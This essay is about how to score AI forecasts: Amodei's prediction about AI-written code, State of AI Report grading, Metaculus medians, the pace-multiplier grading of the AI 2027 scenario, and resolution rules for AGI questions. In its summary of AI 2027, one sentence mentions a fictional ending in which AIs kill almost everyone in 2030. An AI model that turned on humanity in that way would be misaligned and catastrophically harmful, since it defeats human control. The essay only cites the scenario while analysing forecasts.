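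A more charitable reading covers only code written at Anthropic. In October 2025 several articles reported Amodei as saying that AI was already writing 90% of that code, which would make the forecast only about a month late. But Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the figure was not true even there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that Claude had written "more than 80%" of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company would presumably have said 90% if it had reached that figure.

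Some engineers had gone further. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, said AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). This doesn't show that Amodei's forecast came true, because the forecast wasn't about one engineer who builds an AI coding tool. The result also depends on how code is measured, since counting every line would give a lot of weight to generated code that nobody uses.

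Microsoft's Kevin Scott projected that AI would generate 95% of all code within five years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. If AI reaches that share in 2029, Scott and Amodei will both have been right about the direction, but only Scott about the date. Excusing Amodei as "early" would ignore that difference.

In a 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for three years of general progress, which is what he was describing. But it is two to four times as long as the six months he allowed for his forecast about code.

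### How much lateness a forecast can absorb

The room a forecast leaves for later dates depends on how sure the forecaster was of the deadline. Suppose Simon, Hinton and Amodei each had an exponential curve. The table shows the chance that each would have given to a wait at least as long as the real one:

| Forecast | Stated wait | Real wait | Chance if 50% sure of the deadline | Chance if 90% sure |
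|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 6% | 0.01% |
| AI is better at interpreting scans of all kinds | 5 years | Over 10 years | 25% | 1% |
| AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code | 6 months | Over 14 months | 20% | 0.5% |

The last row assumes that "more than 80%" meant less than 90%. A forecaster who had been 50% sure could reasonably call Hinton's or Amodei's miss bad luck, and it would not be absurd to say the same of Simon's. If the forecaster had been 90% sure, any of the three misses would be hard to explain that way. Hinton's "completely obvious" sounds much more like 90% than 50%, and neither Simon nor Amodei worded his forecast as a 50% chance.

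### Counting late arrivals as misses

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the next edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. A prediction that comes true late stays a miss, on the grounds that a forecast must be able to turn out wrong by its deadline.

The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It was a miss in 2019 and still counts as one, although chips were central to US export controls by 2022. The 2023 edition predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. That was also a miss a year later, although it has since come true.

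Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses, a hit rate of 48%. Counting those two predictions that came true late as hits would raise the rate to 51%, so the rule against doing so lowers it only slightly. The rule also keeps the grades final, since the graders never have to decide how late a prediction can come true and still count as a hit.

But they have applied it unevenly. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the reason for each grade. The prediction of a billion-dollar training run got a miss with the comment "let's give it another year". A prediction that regulators would investigate a generative AI company over the 2024 US election got a partial with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", though it should have stayed open if there was still time.

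The graders have also been more lenient about near misses in size than in time. The 2021 edition predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best one's 90.88% accuracy with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model they cited reached 89.53% with about a fifth as many, and they called it a hit because it "almost matched". They also counted a hit for a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of specialised chips. The 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds", despite a stated policy of never editing the original wording. Marking those two as misses would lower the hit rate to 45%.

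### Hit-or-miss ledgers

AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled 5 of 11, with one hit and four misses, which it displays as 20%. That figure doesn't establish that four in five AI forecasts fail, because it covers only five predictions, all selected for being loud.

Hits can be recorded early, but misses only at the deadline, which by itself would make the hit rate look too high at first, as Lehmann found. In this ledger, a stronger effect lowers the rate, because people who expected fast progress named the nearest dates and their misses are recorded first. The four misses had deadlines of 2021 or 2025, while forecasts for 2029 and later are still open. The 20% hit rate describes short-dated predictions by famous people, a much narrower group than AI forecasts in general.

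Selecting the most startling predictions makes this worse. Suppose 100 researchers guess when a milestone will arrive, their guesses are spread evenly from 5 to 25 years, and it arrives after 15. As a group, they were not biased. But if a ledger logs only the ten most startling guesses, they will all fall between about 5 and 7 years, and all ten will be misses. Tetlock found that overconfident forecasters tend to be more prominent in the media, so journalists may do some of the selecting before anyone compiles the ledger. Hinton's remark about radiologists is now probably his best-known forecast, but he has said he thought of it only as part of a lecture at a hospital, not as a public statement.

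Scoring forecasts only as hits or misses also favors late deadlines, so forecasters can improve their records by adding a decade to every forecast. If a milestone arrives after 15 years, "within 14 years" is a miss by one year, but "within 25 years" is a hit even though its deadline is ten years too late.

The ledger's only hit is Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, but he gave that a 16% chance, and the ledger doesn't record probabilities. If no AI had won, it would presumably have listed a miss, even though he had put 84% on that outcome. His Brier score of 0.71 is fairer because it takes the probability into account.

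### How an honest forecast moves when nothing happens

Forecasters who give later dates as time passes are not necessarily making excuses. If date s arrives without the milestone, an honest forecaster has to remove the probability they had put on dates up to s and scale up the rest so that it adds to 100%. The new curve is

F(t | not by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

Under the forecast of 10% by the end of 2027, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2040, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2040 falls to (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 80%, if 2030 ends without it. The new median is the date at which the old curve reached 75%, which is early 2037 if we join the points with straight lines. The median moves more than six years later, although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything.

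More generally, the new median is the date at which the old curve reached (1 + F(s))/2. While the event hasn't happened, waiting can only move the median later and lower the probability for a fixed deadline, so a median that moves earlier must have another cause.

With an exponential curve, the median remaining wait never changes. Someone with a three-year median will say "three years from now" every day until the milestone arrives, and can be honest each time. But a person who says this for 15 years must have been almost certain of the pace at the start. If they had instead given even odds to a pace with a three-year median and a pace with a 20-year median, their overall median would have been about 7 years. After 15 years without the milestone, the formula gives only a 5% chance that the fast pace was right, and their median for the remaining wait should have grown to about 19 years.

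### The Metaculus medians

In 2020, a Metaculus user called Anthony posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, where "weakly general" means that a single system can pass a particular set of tests. In July 2025, the community's median forecast was 2 May 2027, with quartiles of 28 December 2025 and 9 May 2030.

When 28 December 2025 passed without such a system, a quarter of the forecast's probability was on dates that had already passed. The new median should have been the date when the old curve reached 62.5%, halfway in probability between the median and the upper quartile, which was about November 2028. By mid-May 2026, with still no such system, the median would have moved to about April 2029.

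The real median moved much less. At some point between mid-May and late October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The crowd seems to have become more optimistic by 14 months or more, because the median moved only four months later when the passage of time alone should have moved it by at least 18. Anyone who compared only the medians would see the four-month delay and miss this shift.

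Part of the gap could come from people who don't update. A forecaster who entered a curve in early 2025 and never returned would still have probability on dates that have passed, which keeps the median earlier. But old forecasts can't explain why the upper quartile moved six months earlier. In July 2025 the crowd gave a 75% chance of weakly general AI by 9 May 2030. By the end of December 2025, the months that had passed without it should have lowered this to 67%, but it rose above 75%. Either some forecasters moved their curves earlier, or the newcomers who raised the number of forecasters from 1,663 to about 1,800 expected it sooner.

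Other figures support this. In late October 2025 the median on Anthony's question was 17 October 2027, and over the next six to twelve months it moved about six weeks earlier. Over the same period, the median on a stricter Metaculus question about general AI moved about two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030, and its upper quartile moved from June 2045 to October 2036. The shift on the stricter question doesn't fit the common joke that AGI is always the same number of years away.

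### Telling honest updating from a deadline that always moves

A forecaster who stated a curve can use it with the formula to calculate the date that waiting alone would produce. The forecaster then has to explain any difference between that date and the new one with news. For the Metaculus question, the crowd would need to point to encouraging news that explains a difference of about 14 months.

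If a forecaster gave only a date and it has passed, it is too late to get a full probability curve for that deadline. A scorer can still ask for one for the next deadline, along with the median the forecaster will give if that date also passes. The event being forecast also has to stay the same. Hinton later narrowed his 2016 forecast from radiologists' work in general to image analysis. That may be what he meant at the time, but a scorer should treat it as a new forecast and leave the old result in place.

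A long series of revisions is more revealing than any single one. A forecaster's probability for a fixed date should already reflect what they expect to learn, so it shouldn't drift predictably. If someone's probability of AGI by 2035 falls at every revision, and by more than the passing of time without AGI explains, they probably started too high and are still lowering it too little each time. A few falls in a row could just reflect unexpected evidence that AGI is further away.

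Scorers also have to keep old forecasts on the record, because the latest forecast alone would not show repeated failures. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a milestone will arrive within two years, and repeats this every two years for a decade without it arriving. Each forecast allowed a 20% chance of failure, so any one failure could be bad luck. But if the forecaster's probabilities were right, the chance that all five would fail was 0.03%.

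## Measuring progress against a dated scenario

If a forecaster has described and dated each step towards a milestone, a scorer can check how far AI has progressed through those steps and estimate how fast it is moving. Recording only that a forecast missed its deadline doesn't show how close AI came to the milestone.

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AIs learn to automate coding in early 2027. They then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives within about a year. The story has one ending in which AIs kill almost everyone in 2030 and another in which the company slows down and keeps control. It also gives dated figures for test scores, revenue, computing power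 and much else.

In February 2026 Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of AI 2027's five authors, graded its predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes their method in four steps. The forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the fourth step is to estimate how fast events are moving relative to the scenario and adjust the remaining dates to match. The third step requires judgement, and the fourth depends on it, because adjusting the dates can't correct a scenario if events have gone in a different direction.

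### The pace multiplier

The pace multiplier is the observed speed of progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as predicted.

For a single metric, the simplest calculation divides the actual gain by the predicted gain over the same period. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that OpenAI later gave up on, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, so

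pace = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

On this linear reading, progress was about a fifth as fast as predicted.

A scorer can also compare how long the scenario and reality took to reach the same point. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation was at that level in October, after six months, so the pace was about a third of what was predicted. Calling the same miss "four months late" makes it sound much milder, but at a third of the predicted pace, an event due after two years would be four years late.

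When a quantity grows exponentially, its measured pace depends on the scale. Suppose a scenario predicts that it will double four times in a year, and it doubles three times. It has grown eightfold instead of sixteenfold, so its pace is 47% of the predicted pace (7/15) if measured by the amount gained, but 75% if measured in doublings. Doublings are the better choice if the predicted growth rate is constant, because 75% is then also the ratio of the predicted time to the actual time. The scenario predicted eightfold growth in nine months, and it took twelve.

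### How 15 predictions became 65%

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that progress on the quantitative metrics was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, and growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, but progress on SWE-bench was far behind.

Their main aggregates, which combined the results by category, ranged from 58% to 66%. Combining the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures because most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, not how much computing power companies will have.

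Weighting alone can produce a gap of this size, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the seven computing predictions had an average pace of 0.95 and the other eight averaged 0.575. The mean over all 15 would be 0.75. If computing were instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four averaged 0.575, the mean would be 0.65.

The graders also had to decide what the scenario had predicted. One metric was the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. AI Futures Project reports that this length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' April 2025 model. But the graph the authors had originally shared contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph. Progress was therefore on schedule if measured against the model, which better reflects what the authors believed, but about a third too slow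 if measured against the graph that readers saw.

A different problem arose with "uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes the software side of AI research. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published an experiment in which programmers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use AI tools. The scenario's authors lowered their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the start. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5, and uplift actually rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The pace is zero if the scorer keeps the scenario's starting point of 1.2, and two thirds if the scorer corrects it to 1.0. One of the authors, replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, said that the grading was arguably too harsh on this metric.

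### Turning pace into new dates

To redate the scenario, the authors stretched the time since publication:

new date = publication date + (predicted date − publication date) / pace

*AI 2027* came out about a quarter of the way through 2025. Taking the start of 2027 for full coding automation and the end of 2027 for superintelligence gives waits of 1.75 and 2.75 years, which the formula lengthens as follows:

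| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | SWE-bench alone | May 2034 | July 2039 |
| 0.58 | Lowest of the main aggregates | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean over individual predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median over individual predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

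The authors then used a separate model to adjust the dates in the 65% row, because they expected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow down. This moved the start of the period to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030. The adjustment delays coding automation by about half a year, which is more than lowering the pace from 75% to 65% would.

A preliminary revision in July 2026 raised the overall pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Kokotajlo relied on the 75% figure only lightly, moving his own forecast one month earlier. He was more impressed that it roughly agreed with extrapolations of trends in uplift, revenue and the length of tasks AI can do. But the pace multiplier is partly based on those trends, so the agreement is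 weaker evidence than it seems.

### When the predicted path accelerates

The formula applies one multiplier to the whole path, but in *AI 2027*, AI improves fairly steadily until the end of 2026 and then explosively, as it takes over AI research. Progress in 2025 may reveal little about whether the explosion will happen.

Suppose a scenario predicts that a measure of AI ability will double in the first six months, and that each later doubling will take 15% less time than the one before. The measure would then become infinite after 40 months. Now suppose that every doubling really takes six months. After one year there have been 2.0 doublings instead of the predicted 2.2, a pace of 91%. The formula would delay the infinite point to 44 months, but with a constant doubling time the measure never becomes infinite. The pace falls to 71% after two years and 42% after three, but by then it is too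 late for an early forecast.

Events have also moved faster than an early grade suggested. The February grading covered progress up to the end of 2025, so it excluded Claude Opus 4.6. One of its authors told a reader that including the newest models probably wouldn't have changed the result much. Less than two months after the grading, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had found Opus 4.6 so impressive. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

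A larger reversal came in November. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, a level the scenario reached in its 24th month. Only 19 months had passed since publication, so events were five months ahead, moving at about 1.26 times the scenario's pace. Uplift, a closely related metric, had been one of the scenario's weakest results in both gradings. Even the most aggressive of the authors' August models had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November.

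The authors now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. However, METR's estimate is quite uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and points out that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

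### Choosing and dropping metrics

A metric with a ceiling can make progress look slow even when AI is still improving. Because of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a model that solved every sound task and failed the rest would have scored at most about 84%, just below the 85% that *AI 2027* predicted for mid-2025. Its pace could not have exceeded about 0.9, however good it was at programming. The ceiling doesn't explain a score as low as 74.5%, but it makes the test a poor measure for later dates.

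The August regrading left out the old benchmark predictions, which was reasonable but removed one of the worst results, SWE-bench. If SWE-bench had been one of five equally weighted metrics with an average pace of 0.65, dropping it would have raised the average of the other four to about 0.76 without any change in AI. The regrading also left out the predictions about computing power in late 2025, most of which had been on schedule, and this probably lowered the average. A scorer who wants to know whether progress sped up between February and August should compare the same metrics on both dates.

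Public awareness of AI was the scenario's biggest error in August. The survey the authors had used showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who are interested in it. One of the authors accepted that readers should generally trust the chosen metric over his impressions, but he thought perhaps awareness should never have counted towards timelines, since public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster.

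Metrics, deadlines and cutoffs should all be chosen before the result is known. So should the method of averaging, which can matter as much as the choice of metrics. If one metric moves at half the predicted speed and another at double, the arithmetic mean of the two speeds is 1.25 times the prediction, which suggests that events are ahead of schedule. The geometric mean treats half and double as equal errors in opposite directions, so it is 1, which suggests that events are on schedule.

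### Authors as their own graders

Lifland and Kokotajlo had a stake in the result, as Kurzweil did with his own predictions, but they seem to have been much stricter with themselves than he was. They chose an unflattering headline figure over the higher averages and kept the harsher reading of uplift.

The authors had more freedom in scoring the story's qualitative predictions, most of which they judged to be on pace. Some of these were very safe. For example, the scenario says that OpenBrain has a written document to guide its model's behaviour, which the authors acknowledged was already true of AI companies when they published. They recorded some misses, such as a race between the leading American companies that was closer than predicted. A reader pointed out another that they had left out. The scenario seemed to imply that companies would use their best models privately for months, but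 the public was getting them about a month later. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

At least one outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more generous. It concluded that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially all come true by the end of September. The scenario was about five months old, so a one-month delay means progress at roughly 80% of the predicted pace. But "all" is too strong, because the best SWE-bench score was still 81% at the end of the year. Another independent project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, follows 53 of the predictions and reports that risks have been arriving before capabilities, a pattern that a single multiplier would not show.

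### The story and its authors' probabilities

Even a perfectly measured pace doesn't show whether the authors were good forecasters. A pace multiplier is not a proper scoring rule because it doesn't account for probabilities. Someone who was certain of the scenario and someone who gave it a 5% chance would both get 65%.

*AI 2027* gives dates for its events despite considerable uncertainty about when they would happen. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast, Lifland said the dates matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median was somewhat later by the time they published, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. One of Lifland's reasons for writing a scenario was that it reaches a wider audience than an abstract argument. In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a co-author of the scenario said it had been at roughly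 his 80th percentile for aggressiveness, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of anything faster.

In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The later dates were on record from the start, so the note was not just another "off on timing" defence. *Timelines Forecast* (2025), AI Futures Project's supplement to the scenario, gave three forecasts for a superhuman coder, with medians of 2028, 2030 (Lifland's) and 2033. Readers may understandably have missed this, because the scenario's introduction called it the authors' "best guess".

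The 65% pace was faster than those medians implied. Under the authors' formula, coding automation would need a pace of 54% to arrive in mid-2028, 33% in mid-2030 and 21% in mid-2033. The February result therefore suggested that the scenario was too fast and the three medians were too late. But Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't adopt the formula's dates. At the time, Lifland's median for full coding automation was in the early 2030s and Kokotajlo's was in 2029.

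To grade the three forecasts properly, we have to score their curves, but so far we learn very little from doing so. The forecasts with medians of 2028 and 2030 both gave about a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2026. If 2026 ends without one, both will have a censored log score of 0.11. The pace multiplier is useful because it uses evidence available years before the curves can be told apart.

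Forecasters could get the benefits of both methods by giving a probability for each step along the way. Suppose one author had given a 20% chance that SWE-bench scores would reach 85% by mid-2025, and another had given 80%. Since scores fell short of 85%, their Brier scores would have been 0.04 and 0.64, and anyone could have calculated them that summer.

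## Writing rules that decide whether and when a milestone was reached

A forecast that AI will score 85% on SWE-bench is fairly easy to settle, because the test produces a number. Artificial general intelligence has no such number, so anyone who asks when it will arrive has to write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether and when AI reached a milestone. Writers rarely foresee everything that can go wrong with these rules, such as a contest closing, a company dropping its own categories, or a judge leaving.

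### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

The Metaculus question on weakly general AI, which opened in January 2020, is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200. Metaculus still listed it as open in late October 2026. It requires one AI system that can meet four conditions, which the table gives as they stood in a 2023 copy of Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020):

| The system must be able to | Position in late 2026 |
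|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type" used to award silver in the Loebner Prize | The contest has ended, so someone would have to stage an equivalent |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Almost certainly met |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's maths section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score almost certainly met, training data uncheckable |
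| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Apparently untested |

In a Turing test, judges chat by text with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a regular contest of this kind. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes its final, in which each of four judges questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes in every round. A program won silver if it fooled half the judges. The last contest, in 2019, had no judges.

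The words "of the type" allow someone else to run a similar test, and Metaculus's administrators have said they would expect the judges to be well informed and to try to expose the machine. Metaculus's *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) was about the prize itself, so a similar test could not substitute for it, and was resolved as "Ambiguous".

The word "reliably" causes a separate problem, because even an AI that imitated people perfectly would fail almost a third of the time. Every judge would have to guess and would be wrong half the time, so the AI would fool at least two of the four in 11 contests out of 16.

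Developers also have little reason to build a program that passes for a person. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze prize in 2018, pointed out that knowing Norway's exact population makes a program seem less human. A Manifold trader sold their shares in a market about a Turing test partly because the leading models are constrained not to appear human, which they expected to cause a delay of years.

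The next two conditions, on Winograd schemas and SAT maths, are much easier. A Winograd schema tests common sense with an ambiguous pronoun, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on a large test of this kind and reached about the 89th percentile in SAT maths, and models have become much better since then. The question also limited the number of SAT exams in a model's training data, which outsiders can't check because developers don't publish the data. Copies of the question from 2026 no longer include that limit. Removing it makes the question easier to settle, but it also changes the event that earlier forecasters were predicting.

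Montezuma's Revenge is hard for AI because a player has to do a lot before earning any points. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly identified that it should fetch a key but consistently failed to carry out the moves. Newer models are better at games. In June 2026 Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, although that game doesn't require quick reflexes. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 20 Atari games, but each run lasted only 30 seconds. Nobody seems to have published a 100-hour attempt at Montezuma's Revenge by a current general-purpose model.

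The four abilities must also belong to one "unified" system that can, for example, explain its SAT answers or report its progress during the game. This rules out a bundle of specialised programs, but may or may not rule out a language model that writes its own program to play Montezuma's Revenge. A developer could train one model on exactly these four tasks, which would satisfy the wording without making the model general in any interesting sense.

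The question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system could do all this. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the vote comes years later.

A vote in 2028 could therefore establish that weakly general AI arrived in 2026, so forecasters can reasonably keep some probability on dates that have passed. For the same reason, the passage of time alone should have moved the Metaculus median by somewhat less than the 18 months calculated earlier.

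### Stricter and looser definitions

Metaculus has a stricter question about "general AI", which was also still open in late October 2026. Its criteria, as copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, require a two-hour Turing test that can include images and audio, and a robot that can assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions. The system must also do well on a large set of questions from many academic subjects and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. One successful Turing test is enough, which avoids the problem with "reliably". A committee can also resolve this question without waiting for a dispute.

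Manifold's market is supposed to follow Metaculus's criteria, but the two texts now differ. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every academic subject and 90% on average, while a February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* requires only the average. An AI that averaged 92% but got 70% in one subject would therefore fail under Manifold's text but pass under the Longterm Wiki copy. Dropping the 75% rule was probably sensible, because the dataset contains wrong answers, and enough of them in one subject could make 75% unattainable. But traders on Manifold need to know which version applies.

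The most carefully written rules are for a bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes a Turing test before the end of 2029. Under the procedure in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview the computer for two hours and each of three people for two hours, making 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

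In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was widely reported to have passed the Turing test. The Daily Dot explained that this didn't settle the bet under these rules, because the chatbot's conversations lasted five minutes and it needed to fool only 30% of the judges. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* counts only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet.

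Even so, the rules don't state how many trials the computer has to pass. A session must include at least three, each with its own interviews and votes. The number required could decide the bet, because a computer that nobody could tell from a person would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It would therefore pass the ranking part of a trial only about half the time, or somewhat more often because of ties. The committee that runs the test should set the number well before 2029.

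Other definitions are about work rather than conversation. In the April–May 2026 survey of its expert panel, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

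A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, requiring a commercial system to beat the top human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition sets a higher standard of performance but doesn't limit cost. A system slightly better than the 90th percentile would be AGI under the article's definition but not the footnote's.

Small changes in wording can greatly change people's forecasts. Hadshar reported how participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament answered questions about several versions of advanced AI:

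| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly, by 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| World output in one year is at least 15% above its previous record, by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |
| One system passes a Turing test, two knowledge and coding tests, and Montezuma's Revenge | Median 2060 | Median 2046 |

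The superforecasters gave AGI a lower probability by 2070 under one definition than by 2050 under another. The comparison is rough, because more people answered the 2070 questions, which were in a follow-up survey without incentives for accuracy. But quoting either figure as "the superforecasters' probability of AGI" would leave out the definition, which is the most important part.

Definitions also explain how some people could declare in 2026 that AGI had arrived while the median forecast on Metaculus was still in the future. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes claims about AI, replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions.

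The research firm Forrester did have a definition, published in August 2025. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declared that Astra had reached the first of four stages, "competent AGI". The three criteria are building tools, learning by itself and collaborating, and by Forrester's own account, Astra barely meets the last two. For example, it loses what it has learned at the end of each session. A "competent" AGI also needs close supervision and works within a specific domain, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by "general".

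Forrester deserves credit for writing down its criteria beforehand. But it was wrong to say that 2026 was a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, because it had itself predicted that this stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030. The State of AI Report's "AGI 2027" prediction, from October 2026, doesn't define AGI. It had already come true under Forrester's definition when it was published, but it could easily fail under LEAP's.

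### Able to do it, or seen to do it

Metaculus accepts a developer's statement that its system could pass. This saves the expense of running the tests but relies on the word of a company with a commercial interest in the answer. Requiring a demonstration removes this problem, but someone has to organise it. Under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, whoever calls for an early test has to raise the money, and the Long Now Foundation doesn't have to hold more than two before the final one in 2029. A computer that could pass in 2026 might therefore not take the test until 2029, so the bet can settle whether a computer passes by the deadline but not when one first could.

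A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had a milder version of this problem. It asked forecasters to predict the best score on several tests by the end of 2025, but the answers could reflect only the models that had been tested. Epoch AI noted that the answer for RE-Bench was the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the test's seven AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, but nobody had tested them.

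The rules should also specify what software the model may run with. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which improved the model's memory. A question about reaching 90% would have resolved yes if the rules allowed OpenAI's software and no if they allowed only the organisers'.

### What outsiders can see, and when

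LEAP's definition excludes a system that a company uses only internally, no matter how much it speeds up the company's work. A rule that counted private systems would better match what people want to know, but judges might never see the evidence.

Hidden information can affect even a question about revenue. AI Digest asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, and gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. A forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have answered $14.1 billion using the old figure and $19.2 billion using the newer one.

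The date of the milestone can be the day AI achieves it, the day someone announces it, or the day the judges agree it was reached. Suppose a company builds AGI in 2030, releases it in 2031 and convinces most of the LEAP panel in 2033. Under LEAP's rule, the milestone date is 2033, so a correct forecast of 2030 is scored as three years too early. Metaculus uses the date of the first public description, which is probably the best compromise, because outsiders can check it and it doesn't depend on how long judges take to agree.

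Questions about dates also need an option for "later or never". In Manifold's *AGI When?*, where traders bet on the year, one trader asked how to bet against AGI arriving by 2050. Another answered that the option labelled 2049 would also cover anything later. Anyone who read the label literally would have thought they were betting only on AGI arriving in 2049.

### When a stand-in disappears

Many milestones are too hard to measure directly, so question writers use a proxy. AI Digest wanted to know whether AI would become dangerously persuasive, so it asked forecasters in a survey whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of that risk from medium to high by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, and AI Digest annulled the question.

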